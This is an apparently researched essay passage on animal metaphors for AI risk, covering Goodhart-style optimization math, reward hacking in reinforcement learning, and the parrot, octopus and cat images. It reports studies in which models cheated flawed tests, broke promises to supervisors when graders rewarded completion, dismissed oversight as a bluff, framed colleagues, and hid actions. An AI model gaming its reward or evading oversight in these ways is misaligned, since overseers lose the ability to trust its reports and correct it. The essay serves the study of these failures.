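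*Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* (Ruthenis, 2022) offers an image without an animal and lists Veedrac's tiger as an alternative. Unlike a tiger, a death ray has no appetite, and the title attributes the problem to poor aim. The image also allows for a person holding the device, and one reader added that "some idiot" might play with it without aiming at all. This image exaggerates too, because a death ray has no peaceful use.

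### A story or an argument?

A critic on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety, replied sharply to Veedrac's post. The critic was glad that Veedrac had written something but frustrated with the people who upvoted it. The critic thought too many of them were "super confident in their high-level intuitive metaphorical view of consequentialism" (choosing actions for their results) and never looked beneath the metaphors.

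The critic singled out the claim that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. The phrase comes from another reader's summary, which Veedrac had called a reasonable takeaway. Veedrac defended the claim by saying that working out a good plan is a different skill from carrying it out or wanting to.

The critic answered that a system also has to think while it carries out a plan, which is a good objection for long tasks. Someone repairing a hospital's computer network can't write down every step in advance, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A system that does this well has to notice failures and change course, so its skill at planning is hard to separate from its ability to act. The critic thought Yudkowsky's "one line" was right for an unlimited planner but confusing for realistic ones.

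Veedrac replied that the system in the story produces its actions one at a time, and that the criticism had little to do with the post's intended point. The critic then admitted not having read it very carefully and apologized for seeming to doubt Veedrac's motives, but stood by the objection.

The critic also wrote that the post was "more like a story than an argument", which is partly fair. Veedrac shows that a disaster without a motive is conceivable, but doesn't estimate how likely any step is. Still, Veedrac also argues that a plan can do harm even if the system that wrote it meant none, and that argument doesn't depend on the story or the tiger. The tiger appears only in the title and where Veedrac repeats the title.

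*Agents are dangerous* presents another objection to treating agents as mere teeth. On this view, optimization is potentially dangerous, but agents are more likely to be, because an agent with a general ability to search can apply it to anything it understands about the world. It can also give itself more power to optimize. An agent that wants paperclips could rent more computers and search for longer, while a written answer has no such effect until somebody acts on it.

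Complaints about stories in AI safety have continued. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that the field agrees on. They have an interest, since they were answering people who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. But Veedrac's central claim can be put as a calculation, where a mistake is easier to find than in a metaphor about a tiger.

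### Choosing the best of many options

Suppose that a company wants to pick the best plan from a large number of options and can't see how good each one really is. It sees only a score:

score = true value + error

The true value and the error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option can score high because it is good, overrated, or both. Since values and errors vary equally, an option's true value is on average half its score.

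If the company picks the highest-scoring of 100 options, the winning score will average about 3.5, of which about 1.8 is true value and the rest is error. With 10,000 options, the winning score rises to about 5.4 and its true value to about 2.7. The company will be more disappointed, because the winner falls short of its score by 2.7 instead of 1.8, but it will also have a better plan. In this example more optimization does no harm, and someone who responded to the word "tiger" by searching less would end up with worse plans.

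The result depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, but human height does not, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. A score could have heavy-tailed errors if, for example, a few plans exploit a fault in the scoring program and receive absurdly high marks.

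One standard heavy-tailed distribution is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, for which doubling the size of a large error makes it about eight times rarer. If the errors follow it and true values stay normal, the average true value of the winner is roughly:

| Options compared | With normal errors | With heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
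| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, choosing the top scorer from 100 options is better than picking at random, but choosing it from a million is hardly better. The top score keeps rising, but nearly all of it is error. This *t*-distribution is also more spread out than the normal one, so the two columns differ in more than their tails. A wider normal distribution would lower the figures in the middle column, but they would still rise from row to row.

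Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They considered accepting only options that score above a threshold, then continually raising that threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with it, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit.

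### Does this happen in training?

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning face the same problem, because the reward is a proxy with errors in it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

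Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward is fairly accurate for outputs like the original model's, so a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward's errors much.

Kwa and colleagues showed that this protection can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose one in a million of the original model's outputs mistakenly receives a reward of one million. If training raises this to one in 10,000, the average reward rises by about 99, while the KL divergence is less than 0.001. The trained model behaves almost exactly as before and is hardly more useful, but it scores much better on the developers' measure. With a heavy enough tail, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty.

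That doesn't mean training will find such a model. The researchers expect that both the reward and the KL divergence would usually grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot-written texts as well. The rewards mostly looked normal, but one of the three tests was ambiguous. When they searched for a high-scoring text, the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

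These results are reassuring about those two reward models, which are small by current standards. They are weaker evidence about rewards for agents, which can come from a test program or a bank balance and may have quite different errors. The researchers warn that future rewards could be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are.

The independence assumption is even less plausible, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They cite a racing game in which an AI agent got a high score without completing the course. In such cases, the behavior that raises the score replaces the behavior people wanted, so true value can fall even if no single error is enormous. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which a model's real performance began to decline once training had taken it too far from the original. The bell-curve example never shows such a decline,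 so it probably understates the risk of heavy optimization.

### How much harm can the winner do?

An option with a low true value is not necessarily dangerous. The racing agent wasted some time in a game, and a bad plan for getting paperclips may only produce a bad delivery. The winning option can cause a disaster only if it is also able to do a great deal of damage.

Suppose that one option in 10,000 is a harmful trick that always gets the top score. The chance that the company picks a trick is

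1 − 0.9999ᴺ

where *N* is the number of options it compares. With 100 options the chance is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 63%. If the company uses the winner to choose the wording of an advertisement, a trick might cost it a few customers. If the winner controls the company's servers, a trick might delete its records. The chance is the same in both cases, but the expected damage is very different.

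The harm in this calculation depends on the errors in the score, the amount of selection and the actions available, and the word "tiger" gives an engineer no information about any of them. The harm doesn't require malice, though a malicious system would make it worse by offering harmful options far more often than one time in 10,000.

Readers of Veedrac's post argued about the last of these. One gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom. Building the instrument might require dangerous technology, but the result is a harmless number on paper, so the reader concluded that the danger lies in the process of optimizing rather than in its results. Veedrac answered that the number is harmless because it has so little room to be anything else. A dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram is harmless too, but a baseball optimized for speed without limit "ends the world" because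 it would release an enormous amount of energy.

Another reader explained why extreme results so often go wrong. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, such as temperature and the share of oxygen in the air. A process that pushes one quantity to an extreme usually disturbs others, and nothing keeps those in the range people need unless somebody included them in the measure being optimized. This explains the danger better than hunger does, but it applies only to optimization powerful enough to change the whole environment. Nobody needs to fear a program that finds the shortest route between two addresses, though it optimizes too.

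### What an engineer would do about it

Each picture of the danger directs an engineer's attention to a different part of the system:

| Picture | Advice | Where the advice falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI as a tiger | Find bad motives and remove them | The harm may come from a faulty score |
| "Optimality is the tiger" | Limit selection pressure | If errors are small, this gives up good results for nothing |
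| Score as value plus error | Improve the proxy | A search may find errors that nobody thought of |
| Agents as teeth | Restrict actions | Advice can do damage if people follow it, and some tasks need dangerous actions |

To limit selection pressure, engineers can compare fewer options, stop training sooner or strengthen the KL penalty. In the example with normal errors, cutting the options from 10,000 to 100 lowers the winner's true value from 2.7 to 1.8, but with heavy-tailed errors the same cut raises it from 0.2 to 0.7. Engineers therefore have to study the errors before deciding whether to search less, though Veedrac's title makes the decision look obvious.

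Improving the proxy is often the better choice when it is possible. If the company in the example halved the normal errors in its score, the highest-scoring of 100 options would have a true value of about 2.2. To do as well with the old score, the company would have to compare about 800 options. Engineers can also cap the reward, so that an absurd error counts no more than an excellent answer. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure they describe. However, the score can then no longer distinguish between options that reach the cap, some of which may be good and some faulty.

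Restricting what a model can do helps even when engineers know nothing about the errors. They can run the model's code on an isolated computer, withhold passwords, or require a person to approve payments and deletions. Veedrac's owner was safe because they read the program and decided not to run it. But approval works only if the person can judge what the plan will do. Yudkowsky's example in the debate was a design for tiny self-replicating machines, which a human reviewer would probably not understand well enough to check.

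The ordinary tiger image still has some use. If training has given a system harmful goals, improving how it scores paperclip plans will not remove them, and the system may look for ways around restrictions. Engineers would need to look for motives as well as faulty scores. They would be wrong to stop after finding no motive, as Veedrac's owner nearly did.

### Agents built on purpose

In the 2022 story, a text predictor unexpectedly proposes an agent. As of 2026, companies build agents on purpose, using much the same loop as the paperclip program. One of Veedrac's readers predicted that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. Another wondered whether OpenAI would train its models not to write programs that call the model again, even if that made them somewhat less useful. Companies have instead sold agents that can start and direct other agents.

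This supports Veedrac's claim that agents are an obvious tool for getting things done, since companies arrived at the same solution that the model in the story produced. The story's reassuring ending also no longer applies. The owner in 2022 could decline to run an unexpected program, but a customer who pays for an agent has already decided to let it run commands. The remaining choices are which commands it can run, on which computers and with whose approval.

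However, the list of reasons why the model has no wants or plans poorly describes current agents. A reader challenged parts of it in 2022, pointing out that a text predictor can carry a plan forward by writing it down and reading it again. Agents now work this way for hours. Developers also reward them for completing whole tasks, so training selects for whatever behavior leads to a high score over many steps. That can include persistence, recovering from mistakes, and cheating that the test fails to catch.

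Developers now also optimize the behavior of agents, which makes it harder to treat optimization as the tiger and agents as its teeth. An agent trained this way may also acquire something like goals of its own. Veedrac was right that harm doesn't require a motive, but we can no longer assume a system has no motive just because it began as a text predictor.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face partly fit the story, because they were carrying out an assigned task. But the concealment Hinton described fits the story's innocent text predictor less well. The agents may have hidden their actions only because that helped with the task, or training may have made concealment a habit. An engineer would need to know which, because a better-defined task might prevent the first kind of concealment but probably not the second.

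## Dogs and treats: animal training as a picture of reinforcement learning

Whether training has made concealment a habit depends on how rewards change a model, which people often explain by comparing it to a dog being trained with treats. A dog that gets a biscuit each time it sits on command learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Some of the Americans who compared AI to an animal had this kind of training in mind. The comparison also points to a risk. If a model wants reward as a dog wants food, it will take the reward without doing the task whenever it can.

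### What psychologists thought the treat did

Computer scientists took the idea of reinforcement learning partly from research on animals. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery honored Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who began developing it as a general theory in the early 1980s, prompted by findings in psychology. According to the association's announcement, animal trainers have known about learning from reward for thousands of years, and in 1950 Alan Turing proposed teaching machines by reward and punishment. Reinforcement learning research also contributed to psychology and neuroscience. According to the US National Science Foundation, Barto and Sutton showed in 1981 that one of their methods explained some learning that an existing psychological model could not, and a 1995 study linked the method to dopamine neurons in the brain.

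Popular accounts still use comparisons to animal training. The Associated Press's *AI pioneers win top prize* compares reinforcement learning to the way trainers mold the behavior of dogs or horses, and mentions "hedonistic machines". OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* describes shaping ChatGPT as "more similar to training a dog than to ordinary programming", though it says the analogy isn't perfect.

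Psychologists disagreed about how a treat affects learning. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, contrasts two early views. Edward Thorndike thought that satisfaction strengthens the link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman thought that animals can learn without reinforcers, and that reinforcers matter mainly because they motivate animals to act. B. F. Skinner avoided the question. According to Macmillan's *Operant Conditioning*, he defined a reinforcer only by its effect on behavior, since praise and a belly rub work as reinforcers for dogs but for hardly any cats.

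The mathematics of reinforcement learning is closer to Thorndike and Skinner than to Tolman, whose account of learning better fits the story of the dog that sits because it wants a biscuit.

### One update, worked by hand

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the reward is a multiplier in a formula:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of ln(probability of the action taken)

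The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. Suppose a model can take only two actions, A and B, and has one adjustable score for each. The scores start out equal, so each action has a probability of 50%. The model happens to take A, and a program gives that a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula raises A's score by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lowers B's by the same amount. (The 0.5 is 1 minus A's probability.) The scores are now 0.1 apart, and the new probability of A is

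1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.525

or about 52.5%. With a reward of 0, nothing would have changed. With a reward of −1, A would have fallen to about 47.5%.

In this example, the model takes an action, and then separate software uses the number 1 to change the model's scores. The model never receives the number, and it doesn't have to perceive or like the reward for the method to work. A dog, by contrast, smells and eats the biscuit, and it liked food before the training began.

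Many current methods also have the model attempt the same task several times and subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, so that only better-than-average attempts become more probable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) points out that once every attempt earns the same reward, these differences are almost zero and the model stops changing, however high the reward is. In the dog-training analogy, the dog would still be getting a biscuit every time.

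*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a forum post, replaces the biscuit story with a grimmer one. Without using biscuits, a breeder asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest, repeating this until one sits on command. The analogy is right to leave out the treat, but it misdescribes the update. A breeder keeps or discards whole dogs, while the formula adjusts every parameter of a single model in a calculated direction.

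### Turner's argument and the replies

The best-known case against the treat picture is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argued that training does not automatically produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He had written a doctorate on reinforcement learning and says he had previously believed the opposite.

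Turner's main example is a robot that learns to put away trash. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press strengthens whatever computations led to the trash going in the can. When the robot later works out what the button does, Turner asks why it would seize it, since its training strengthened thoughts about trash, not about buttons. Like the mothers in Hinton's example, the robot would also have a reason to protect its present goal, because pressing the button would make it care about button-pressing instead of trash.

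One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that aim at reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training favors liking red things as strongly as liking reward. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, from the website of a book that warns of human extinction, likewise says that many different drives could lead an AI to paint a barn red when that earns approval.

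But this answer assumes that a model earns reward only by doing the task. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training tasks have faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. A model that cares about the tasks can pass at most 950, while one that works out what the tests check can pass all 1,000. On the faulty tasks, selection on a proxy does favor the second model. But it doesn't necessarily favor a desire for reward, because a model that had only learned a few tricks would also pass all 1,000.

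*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes another reply, in which the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner had limited his essay to methods like the one above, which adjust behavior without planning ahead. A program that predicts the reward of each option and picks the highest does aim at reward, or at least at its prediction of reward. Developers often train language models with the kind of method Turner discussed, but the trained models can still make plans in words.

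In 2022, Turner argued that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. He later raised the most damaging objection himself, that this doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. In a follow-up essay, he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward.

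Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it, and he separates two things that people call "reward hacking". A dog that touches the floor for half a second and gets its biscuit has found an unintended way to satisfy the trainer. A dog that rips open the bag has taken the reward directly. Turner says models mostly do the first. He counts 8 cases in 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model towards rewriting its own reward function. That is good evidence about the model Anthropic tested, but much weaker evidence about later models with more reinforcement learning.

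### Do models follow the grader?

When the scoring is right, a model that pursues a high score behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself, so the two are hard to tell apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If each copy then shifts toward the behavior the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following what it believes will score well.

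The researchers used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. A later copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

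This is the strongest evidence for the treat picture, because the model's beliefs about the grader affected whether it kept its promises, and the effect grew with more training. The 87% was close to the model's rate before it read any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded. The test can't show whether the model valued a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't meet Turner's standard for reward optimization, which requires a model to interfere with the reward signal.

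*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested similar copies of o3 on a simpler conflict between an instruction and a hint about scoring. The late copy followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released o3, in which safety training had evidently reduced the behavior. The late copy sometimes followed the hint even when told that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it concluded that the threat was a bluff. According to OpenAI figures quoted in a comment under the post, reviewers confirmed that models were reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal coding traffic and 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. One of the researchers thinks these figures are, if anything, too low.

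### What models learn from a flawed reward

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov deliberately trained two downloadable models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with flawed tests. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. But in unfamiliar settings the models commonly tried the first trick they thought of and then gave up, even where a little searching would have uncovered an easy way to a perfect score. In this they were unlike a dog that smells food, which would keep looking. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks, with only a light drive to use them.

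Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS 120b that had also learned to cheat, and their result seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's. They measured whether its code followed a harmless style that the grader supposedly preferred. The gap between the two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a version of Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat changed much less. These findings are compatible with Yudelson and Ivanov's, because the documents told Højmark's models what the grader wanted, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to find out for themselves. Training may have made GPT-OSS very willing to follow a grader without making it good at looking for one.

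Cheating on tests can also spread to other behavior. In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that models that had learned to exploit flawed coding tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom got models to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. Their most affected models misbehaved in roughly 4% to 15% of cases on average. Much of that came from one scenario in which a model could frame a colleague for misconduct, which one model did 71% of the time. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread and are unsure why. Their models had to discover the tricks unaided, while Anthropic's had read about them or had hints in the prompt.

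Character training doesn't reliably prevent the cheating either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for exploiting coding tests. Without the character training, cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. In a second experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests in disguise. The character-trained models changed more slowly, answering 60% of such requests halfway through compared with 82% for the original model, but they ended up at about the same level. In 92% of those harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

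Some of the character training survived, since the models still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks unlike the coding ones. Similarly, a well-trained dog will learn to beg if one family member feeds it at the table, but it may still behave well in the park.

### When the prompt permits the cheating

If reward worked like a dog biscuit, whether the trainer had allowed the trick would make little difference, because the dog would get the same biscuit either way. Researchers have tested something close to this with "inoculation prompting", in which they tell a model during training that the unwanted behavior is acceptable, or even ask for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a model trained only on examples of cheating cheated less afterwards if the training prompts had asked it to cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

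Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, until it cheated almost every time. Models trained without permission to cheat became more misaligned in general. Models whose prompt described cheating as acceptable also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on tests of wider misbehavior as models that had never learned it.

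Although the trick and the reward were the same in both cases, the update formula can explain the difference, because it strengthens whatever produced the action in that context. When the action is permitted, it no longer suggests a bad character, just as insecure code doesn't when it is written for a security course.

But permission has to come at the right point. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the permission prompt. These models spoke well of cheating when questioned, but they ended up more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Part of that misalignment was there before the reinforcement learning began. The researchers suspect that there were too few documents to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model learned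 in pretraining.

The permission prompt hasn't worked everywhere either. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and on two of their tests the worst misbehavior came from models trained with such prompts. But they used a small model and a setting that they later found tends to reduce the spread of misbehavior anyway. Yudelson and Ivanov instead told their models that cheating was evil. The models briefly cheated less and then went back to cheating, with no increase in other misbehavior.

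The bad habit may also persist and return with the right prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it. That is good news if no similar prompt is used again, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that a similar prompt can revive the misbehavior, as Dubiński and colleagues found in repaired models.

### Guarding the bag and watching the habits

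Engineers who think of reward as a treat will try to keep the model away from it by repairing faulty tests, hiding the answers and stopping the model from changing the program that scores it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own language model, describes using a second AI agent to look for exploits in the training tasks. The developers fixed what the agent found and reran it until it couldn't find a successful exploit in any of the tasks.

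This makes sense whichever picture is right, because an update can't strengthen a trick that never succeeds. Jose and Stastny's models did not become more misaligned when trained on a repaired version of the same tasks. But the work may never be finished. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such failures are a structural result of having capable models optimize proxies, and that standard fixes to the training method may not remove them.

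An agent can also learn the wrong behavior when it has no way to cheat for its reward. In one experiment, an agent was trained in a video game where it earned its reward only by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right, because training had reinforced both reaching the coin and running to the right.

Dog trainers also see animals learn the wrong cue. A Scientific American article describes a dog whose owner always says "sit" just as the oven buzzer goes off, until the dog treats the buzzer as a command. The article suggests looking for similar accidental associations when an AI system goes wrong.

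To find such habits, engineers have to ask what else was going on whenever the model scored well. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes one way to find out, in which a program leaves the model's parameters alone and rewrites its instructions to raise the reward. If the scoring has a loophole, the rewritten instructions describe it in plain language, and an engineer can delete those lines and keep most of the legitimate improvement. Ordinary training might still teach a model habits that no instruction would mention.

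The o3 results reveal a limit to watching a model's habits. A model that follows the grader will show good habits whenever it believes a grader is checking for them. To find out what the model has learned, engineers therefore also have to vary what it believes about the scoring, as Højmark and colleagues did.

The dog comparison works best for shaping, in which a trainer rewards small steps towards a trick. Nobody waits for a dog to roll over by chance. The trainer rewards lying down, then leaning to one side, then turning over. The update formula has the same limitation, because it can strengthen only actions that the model has actually taken. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is

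1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08

At a 10% success rate it is about 57%. Developers therefore often start with easier tasks and move on to harder ones. Yudelson and Ivanov used such a sequence to help their models discover exploits, so this method can also teach a model to cheat.

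## Parrots, octopuses and cats: animal images that make AI look less dangerous

Researchers have also used animals to argue that AI is less intelligent than it seems. The best-known examples are an octopus that doesn't understand the messages it sends, a parrot that repeats what it has heard, and a house cat that is smarter than any chatbot. The parrot comes from a paper about the dangers of language models, but people who hear that AI is "just a parrot" may conclude that they have little to fear from it.

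### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help.

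Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intention from the expression. The octopus has seen many expressions but never the intentions behind them, and more messages would only give it more expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

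"Climbing towards NLU" aimed to correct researchers and journalists who wrote that language models "understand" text. It calls the octopus in its thought experiment "hyper-intelligent" and attributes the animal's failure to what it had to learn from, so the paper does not claim that such a system must be stupid. The story is hardly reassuring either, because the octopus successfully impersonates a person in messages to a woman called A, and a bear eats her before she notices.

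The octopus argument is also limited to pretraining on text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning if its text came with photographs, or if program code came with tests that specify the right output. Developers now train many models on images, on people's ratings of answers and on the results of running code, so the argument doesn't settle what these models can learn.

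### The parrot as a warning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance.

Most of the paper is about harm. The researchers warn that text from the web overrepresents some groups. They note that 67% of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men, and that GPT-2's training data came from pages linked on Reddit. A model trained on such text can repeat the prejudices in it to people who take the output seriously. Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with apparent supporters. The researchers also describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

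"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to the expense and environmental impact of ever larger models, and to text for which nobody is accountable. It therefore advises engineers to budget for documenting their training data, collect no more than they can document, and imagine how a project might fail before starting it.

UW News, the University of Washington's news service, presented the paper as a warning about racism and environmental damage. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper. This suggests that Google did not find the paper reassuring.

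The parrot image leaves out an important part of Bender and colleagues' warning, which is that people can't easily tell that a fluent text has no speaker behind it. Parrot owners know that the bird doesn't mean what it says, so they don't rely on it for advice. When "stochastic parrot" is shortened to "just a parrot", listeners hear that the system can't do much, and may miss that people will trust it anyway.

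The parrot image can still protect people from trusting a chatbot's answers too readily. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) describes how a teacher in Texas failed several students in 2023 after asking ChatGPT whether it had written their assignments and getting an incorrect yes. ChatGPT had no record of its past output, and a teacher who thought of it as a parrot would probably have ignored the answer.

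### LeCun's cat

In an October 2024 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, Yann LeCun said large language models were not as smart as a house cat. According to TechSpot, his reasons were that the models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Clark (2024), in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, highlights a stronger claim from the same interview, that models that seem to reason are "merely regurgitating" what they learned in training.

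LeCun means the cat comparison partly as praise for cats. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that animals are "really smart" and that current AI doesn't come close to them in planning or in understanding the physical world. He wants engineers to build what he calls a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A cat about to jump onto a shelf presumably does something similar. A language model instead predicts the next word, and LeCun argues that this method works badly for video because nobody can predict every detail of the next frame. His solution is to predict a simplified description that leaves out the unpredictable details.

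LeCun's cat comparison is therefore part of an argument about research priorities, and he has acted on that argument. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. But he told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would eventually match people in every domain.

The comparison with a cat can't fully justify his lack of concern about extinction, which also rests on his separate argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.

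Each image makes some risks easier to notice and others easier to miss:

| Image | Its original purpose | Risks it brings forward | Risks it plays down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Octopus | To show that text alone can't teach meaning | Trust in answers that have no understanding behind them | Harmful instructions that work |
| Parrot | To warn about ever larger language models | Bias, false fluency, cost, lack of accountability | Loss of control over a capable agent |
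| House cat | To redirect research towards world models | Overestimating systems because they write well | Loss of control over a capable agent |

### The parrot next to the shoggoth

Gupta and colleagues sorted metaphors for ChatGPT by whether they liken it to a human, to an animal, plant or humanoid, or to something inanimate, and by whether they help people use the technology, criticize it, or do both. The parrot, octopus, shoggoth and Venus flytrap are all classed as critical, as are the Terminator and the wolf in sheep's clothing, and no animal, plant or humanoid metaphor is classed as only helping people use the technology.

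The grid shows that a deflating image and a frightening one can express the same distrust. The Venus flytrap is both, because it has no mind and still kills the insects it attracts. But the four researchers chose the metaphors themselves and classified them by discussing their own reactions, so the grid doesn't show how the public understands these images.

Gupta and colleagues' grid also separates the parrot from "autocomplete", which it places among the useful, inanimate things. Maas lists the two together in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. People who call a chatbot a parrot are usually criticizing it, but those who call it autocomplete may be explaining how to use it. An experiment that treated the two metaphors as interchangeable could miss this difference.

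### Do low expectations make people careful?

Modest descriptions of AI may make people more willing to use it. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, who described a conversational agent to users with metaphors that suggested different levels of warmth and competence. The more competent the metaphor made the agent sound, the less people intended to adopt it or wanted to cooperate with it. This is probably because an agent with a modest description is less likely to disappoint. If "parrot" had the same effect, it would work against its inventors' aim of getting people to rely on these systems less.

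That experiment measured people's willingness to use an agent, not their fear of AI. The evidence on fear is mixed. The FrameWorks Institute's definition of AI as a computer process seemed to calm people who expected a takeover, but Hou and colleagues found little effect from replacing human-like wording with plain wording. None of these studies tested the word "parrot". The word could plausibly lower concern about loss of control, but the studies don't show by how much, or whether it also lowers trust.

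The view that computers are only tools has affected engineers' priorities at least once. According to Maas, Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between people and machines, after which Soviet science came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. Research shifted towards managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognize the label "AI" until 1987. But this view had the force of official ideology, so it was much harder to ignore than a critic's metaphor.

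### The images against the systems of 2026

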